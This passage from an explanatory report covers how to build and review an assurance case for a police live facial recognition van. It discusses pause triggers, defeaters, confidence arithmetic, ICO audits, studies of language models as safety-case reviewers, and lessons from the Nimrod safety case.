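| Three | 57% | 12 | 98% |
| Four | 17% | 3 | 79% |
| Five | 4% | Fewer than 1 | 42% |

A limit of three false alerts would stop more than half of all operations in which nothing was wrong. A limit of five would miss many cases in which the rate had doubled, but a doubled rate means only one extra false alert a day, and reviewers should reject most of those. The force operating the van can reasonably accept that risk and stop at five, with a same-day check of the pictures at three. It can then use the running totals from its monitoring to detect a smaller, lasting rise without stopping the van each time.

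The same reasoning does not apply to an unapproved software change or missing logs. A doubled error rate causes a small and roughly known amount of extra harm. But after an unknown change to the software, the force cannot tell whether errors have doubled or risen a hundredfold, and without logs it may never find out.

Some people on the list cannot wait a week for the system to restart. A missing child, for example, may be in danger that afternoon, so officers should start an ordinary search with the child's photograph as soon as the system is paused. After a pause for false alerts, the authorising officer could also approve a short separate list of only the most urgent cases, but would still have to justify scanning everyone on a street to find so few people.

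A pause can also damage a force's reputation, which may discourage future pauses. Essex Police paused voluntarily and had to answer national headlines about bias, while a force that never commissions a test has no such result to explain. Regulators could reduce this disincentive by asking every force to report its triggers, its pauses and the evidence for each restart, and to explain any long period without a pause.

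## Reviewing the finished case

Somebody has to accept or reject the van's assurance case before its first Saturday deployment. Where regulators certify a system, the organisation behind it usually reviews its own case, and the certifying authority then decides whether to accept it (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). British police have no certifying authority for face recognition, so the decision falls to the chief officer who owns the top claim. Because that officer has an interest in using the van, the force should appoint an outside reviewer, hand over the raw test results and logs, and publish the reviewer's reasons.

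### An order for the review

The GSN standard, which defines the notation for drawing these arguments, recommends reviewing them in four stages. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks its structure, checks that the wording is complete and unambiguous, and then tries to defeat the argument. Each stage takes more expertise than the one before, but a long case can exhaust a reviewer in the early stages. A safety case for air traffic control may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, and Yu and colleagues warn that reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may end up commenting mainly on its presentation.

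A police reviewer can start with checks against the real world, because these are quick and may end the review in a morning:

1. Compare the top claim with the actual use.
2. Trace each claim to dated evidence.
3. Look for defeaters.
4. Find evidence and assumptions that support more than one claim.
5. Accept the case, accept it with conditions, or reject it.

For the van, the reviewer compares the top claim with the duty roster, the software's settings and that week's watchlist, and then visits the High Street. The first draft of the claim gave a match threshold of 55, but the force later approved 60. If the claim still says 55, the reviewer should send the case back, because it describes a different system from the one the force is preparing to use. A reviewer who believes that scanning a whole street is always disproportionate will reject the case at this point.

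Tracing means recording when and where somebody gathered the evidence for each claim, on whom, and with which software version and list. Some claims will have no evidence yet. SCSC's guidance accepts such "aspirational claims" while a system is in development, but calls for a critical review so that they do not become self-fulfilling prophecies. By the first Saturday, the van's case should have no aspirational claims left under scope, threshold or action gates. The reviewer should also check which claim each document supports, because even a long vendor's report is padding if it supports none.

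Under the same guidance, authors should justify any difference between the conditions under which the evidence was gathered and those stated in the claim. A list of these differences is the best place to start looking for defeaters.

### Four defeaters in the van's case

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a log showing 30 false alerts when the limit is 20. An undercutting defeater means that the evidence no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true. Suppose the van's case arrives with a threshold of 60 and four undercutting defeaters that its authors have not noticed. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, use a format that records what the flaw is, where it lies and why it matters. Adding a fourth column for the evidence that would settle the doubt makes the format more useful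 to someone who has to decide.

| What is wrong | Where | Why it matters | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory tested version 4.1, but the van runs 4.2 | Threshold | The same score may mean something different | The laboratory's video, run again through 4.2 |
| The test subjects were actors who looked towards the cameras | Threshold | Shoppers look at phones, wear hoods and may be related to people on the list | A staff test in the High Street, then the van's own alerts |
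| Officers had no time limit when they took the trial with false matches | Override | In the street they have 60 seconds | A repeat with limits of 60 and ten seconds |
| The false alert estimate and the officers' trial both used a list of 2,000 images | Threshold and override | The van's list has 18,000 | A new estimate, and new test pairs from a much longer list |

If version 4.2 raised strangers' scores by only 3.5 points, the van's false alerts would roughly double, even if the vendor calls it a minor update. The force could also remove the defeater by installing version 4.1 and changing the top claim to match.

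The use of actors matters because the case has little room for error on misses. The claim requires the system to recognise 80% of listed people, and the laboratory measured 86.7% at a threshold of 60. That margin of less than seven points is smaller than the nine-point spread between the laboratory's test days at a threshold of 55. Actors are also unlikely to have siblings on the watchlist. Shaun Thompson had one, and some people in a street where listed people live and shop will too, so a test with actors may miss a common source of close lookalikes.

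In the trial, officers accepted four of the 50 false matches, or 8%. The claim allows 25%, so their error rate could triple under time pressure and still meet it. But the short list had also made their trial too easy. With 2,000 images on the list and a threshold of 60, only about one passer-by in 180,000 would set off a false alert. The testers could not have found 50 pairs of images similar enough to do that, so nearly all the pairs they used must have been easier to tell apart than those in a real false alert.

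The defeaters also make one another worse. The table starts with the case's estimate for ten Saturdays and adds one correction at a time. The last column gives the chance that the van exceeds 20 false alerts or five mistaken approaches, assuming false alerts occur independently.

| What turns out to be true | Expected false alerts | Expected mistaken approaches | Chance of breaking a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
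| The authors' estimate | 1 | 0.1 | Almost none |
| The list has 18,000 images | 10 | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| Officers also accept 25% of false matches | 10 | 2.5 | 4% |
| Version 4.2 also doubles false alerts | 20 | 5 | 57% |

Nobody knows whether the last two corrections are right. But until someone runs the missing tests, the evidence in the case does not rule out that the top claim is more likely false than true.

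### Evidence that supports two claims

The technical lead owns the threshold subclaim and the head of training owns the override subclaim, so each might see the short list as a small flaw in one test. The reviewer can find shared support by drawing a grid, with every item of evidence and every assumption down the side and the five subclaims along the top, and marking which subclaims each row supports. For any row with more than one mark, the reviewer needs to ask which subclaims would fail together if that item were wrong.

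One piece of evidence can properly support several subclaims, as the alert log does for those on the threshold, action gates and monitoring. But if officers record false alerts as unresolved, all three subclaims lose support at once.

### Why confidence in the parts does not carry over to the whole

Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five subclaims, and that the subclaims are independent. The chance that all five are true is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. The top claim needs all five, so a case that looks strong in every part has almost a one in four chance of being wrong somewhere. To be 95% sure of the whole, the reviewer must be about 99% sure of each part.

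Engineers call this multiplication Lusser's law. Solozobov draws on it for chains of decisions by software agents, where one missing approval can leave a record that looks complete but doesn't establish who authorised an action.

The 77% figure assumes that the subclaims are independent. If they were always true or false together, the chance that all five were true would be 95%. If no two could fail at the same time, it would be 75%. Dependence therefore looks fairly harmless, provided that 95% is the right figure for each subclaim. Authors often arrive at such a figure by taking an assumption for granted. Suppose the threshold and override subclaims are each 95% certain if the list is short, and false if it is long. A reviewer who is 80% sure that the list will stay short should then put the chance that all five hold at 62% (0.8 × 0.77). For the van, the reviewer already knows that the list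 is long, so the 95% figures for those two subclaims don't apply.

Even honest percentages are less exact than they look. A test can give a limit with 95% confidence, but no test can give a percentage for whether the van is lawful. The reviewer should use the multiplication mainly to find the weakest subclaim. If four subclaims stand at 95% and one at 80%, raising the weak one to 95% increases the overall figure more than raising the other four to 98%.

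### Accepting, accepting with conditions or rejecting

The reviewer should reject the van's case as it stands. The force can settle the doubts about the software version, the time limit and the list within a few weeks without scanning any passers-by, so it has no good reason to settle them by using the van on the public. A delay of three Saturdays would mean about 50 fewer correct matches, which is a real loss, though police could look for the same people by other means in the meantime.

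The doubt about the actors is different, because no test before deployment can reproduce everyone who shops in the High Street. Once the force has fixed the rest, the reviewer could accept the case with conditions:

> Before the first Saturday, the system recognises at least 87 of 100 staff in the High Street, using old photographs. The case then covers one Saturday only. The technical lead sends the reviewer every alert and the day's staff results by Wednesday. The van does not go out again until the reviewer agrees in writing.

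A condition needs an owner, a date and a consequence. "The force will continue to monitor performance" has none of these, so a reviewer who accepts it as a condition has accepted the case without conditions. If the system recognised only half the staff, the reviewer should again reject the case, even if there were no false alerts. The van would find about ten people a day instead of 16 or more, and the authorising officer would be judging proportionality on a benefit that the van could not deliver.

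### What an outside audit can support

A force may attach an outside audit to its case. In Britain this will most likely come from the data protection regulator, the ICO. According to Local Government Lawyer, the five forces the ICO had audited by August 2026 accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part. In November the ICO made 29 more to the Metropolitan Police. The five forces averaged about 21 each, but this does not prove that the Metropolitan Police is worse, because the ICO adapts each audit to the force. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) warns readers not to compare it with other audit reports.

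For that report, auditors read selected policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations of the software. They gave the top rating, "high", to both live and retrospective search, and made 17 recommendations. The main areas for improvement were inconsistent retention periods, poor version control and overdue document reviews. The ICO (2025) said in a blog post that the audit looks at governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology". It called the result a "snapshot in time" that does not give approval to other forces.

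An audit of this kind would support the van's subclaims very unevenly:

| Subclaim | What the audit supports | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The force obtained its watchlist images lawfully, assessed the impact on privacy and has a procedure for judging necessity | Whether each of the 18,000 entries is valid on the day, and whether this deployment is necessary |
| Threshold | The force has a process for checking accuracy and bias | The rates of false alerts and misses, overall and by group |
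| Action gates | Staff have defined roles, and a person makes each decision | Whether officers meet the conditions in the street |
| Override | Reviewers have had training | Whether they reject wrong matches |
| Monitoring and pausing | Managers review policies and receive statistics | Whether the force would notice drift, or stop |

The audit is therefore good evidence for part of the scope subclaim, modest evidence for action gates and monitoring, and almost no evidence for the threshold and override. For example, Essex Police received a "reasonable" rating on data protection during its pause over accuracy and bias. The two judgements could both be right because they were about different things. The ICO tells all forces to test routinely for bias from the design, the training data or the watchlist, but it leaves the testing to them.

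Auditors also depend on what they choose to examine and what people tell them. Regular contact with police did not alert the regulator to the bias in the national database's software, and reading policies would not have revealed that some investigators treated a match as more than intelligence. Results for one kind of search may also not apply to another. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, reports that compliance across the five forces was higher for live than for retrospective search.

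### Language models as reviewers

Because review is slow, researchers have tried using language models to do it. Yu and colleagues asked four models to review four published cases, covering a lane-keeping system, part of a self-driving car, a pain-relief pump and a messaging server. The models applied the four stages of the GSN standard, with three styles of instruction and five runs each, which produced 960 reviews.

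The models scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their averages all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but they hardly agreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Some reviews were useful. DeepSeek-R1, for example, pointed out that the pump's case gave no support for its claim that "overinfusion" was mitigated. In other reviews, models referred to parts of the argument that did not exist, or missed duplicate labels they were instructed to find. Step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative. On a scale where 1 is the most informative, average scores were between 2.65 and 3.65 with plain instructions and between 1.1 and 2.05 with step-by-step ones.

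The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so a force should not rely on these numbers as evidence for or against using models as reviewers. Better models would not fix the study's other weakness. Yu and colleagues had no list of the real faults in each case, and one of them rated all the reviews. They could therefore measure how good the reviews looked to an expert, but not what share of the faults the models found.

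Human experts do not supply a firm standard either. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 AI-generated defeaters for a car's cruise control and CERN's particle collider. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. When judging whether the cruise-control defeaters gave a good reason for doubt, the experts agreed on 42 out of 75, about what chance would produce. They then trained software to rate defeaters automatically. Its average F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken labels, was 0.84 out of 1. But the training relied on defeaters that both experts had rated the same, so the score is weak evidence of how well the software would rate disputed ones, where a reviewer most needs help.

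A force can create the missing answer key itself by having someone who is not reviewing the van's case plant ten faults in a copy, including the four defeaters above. That person could then count how many of the faults a human or model reviewer finds and how many false ones the reviewer reports. A model that does well could then list possible defeaters for the real case. It should label each one with the claim it attacks, so that the human reviewer can discard any that cite a claim not in the case. The reviewer still has to decide which of the rest matter.

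### Do assurance cases work?

One long-standing criticism of assurance cases is that they invite bias. An author who has to support a claim will look for support and may stop once they find it. SCSC accepts in its guidance that this can reduce confidence in a case's conclusions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, cites the researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that such cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

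Assurance cases are also criticised for turning into paperwork. The standard example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the safety case between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had missed the key dangers, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway and that their task was to document this. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

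A team that already believes its system is safe will tend to treat the assurance case as a form to fill in. Police forces face this temptation when they have scanned millions of faces and recorded only a few false alerts. The van's case should therefore give the number of open defeaters and unsupported claims on its first page.

Defenders of the method reply that authors should have to list defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) alongside their claims. This helps, but authors can list only the doubts they think of. In Essex, outsiders criticised the force's reliance on other companies' tests after campaigners obtained its equality assessment. Publishing the van's case and inviting objections before the first Saturday would give people outside the force the same chance to criticise it.

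Independent review is another common reply, but Nimrod also shows that formal independence is not enough. According to Haddon-Cave, the project's independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, signed off work without reading BAE Systems' reports. The van's reviewer should record which logs and test results they opened, which claims they tried to defeat, and how.

Defenders also say that a case should be kept up to date. Feakins and colleagues argue that work on it should begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. If the van's force starts writing after it has chosen the software, the street and the list, it can only use the case to defend those choices. If it starts earlier, it can still shorten the list in response to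 a doubt about 18,000 images. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to change how people thought about them, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

None of these replies addresses how little evidence there is that assurance cases prevent harm. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and supporters often cite such long use as a reason to adopt them elsewhere. But long use is much better evidence that regulators accept the method than that it reduces accidents, because the industries using it also improved their designs, training and inspections over those decades.

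Comparing police deployments with and without assurance cases would be slow. At Essex Police's rate of four false alerts in 76 deployments, researchers would need roughly 900 deployments of each kind to be reasonably sure of detecting the effect if assurance cases halved false alerts. They could learn something sooner by planting the same faults in a structured case and an ordinary report, giving each to a different group of reviewers, and counting how many faults each group finds.
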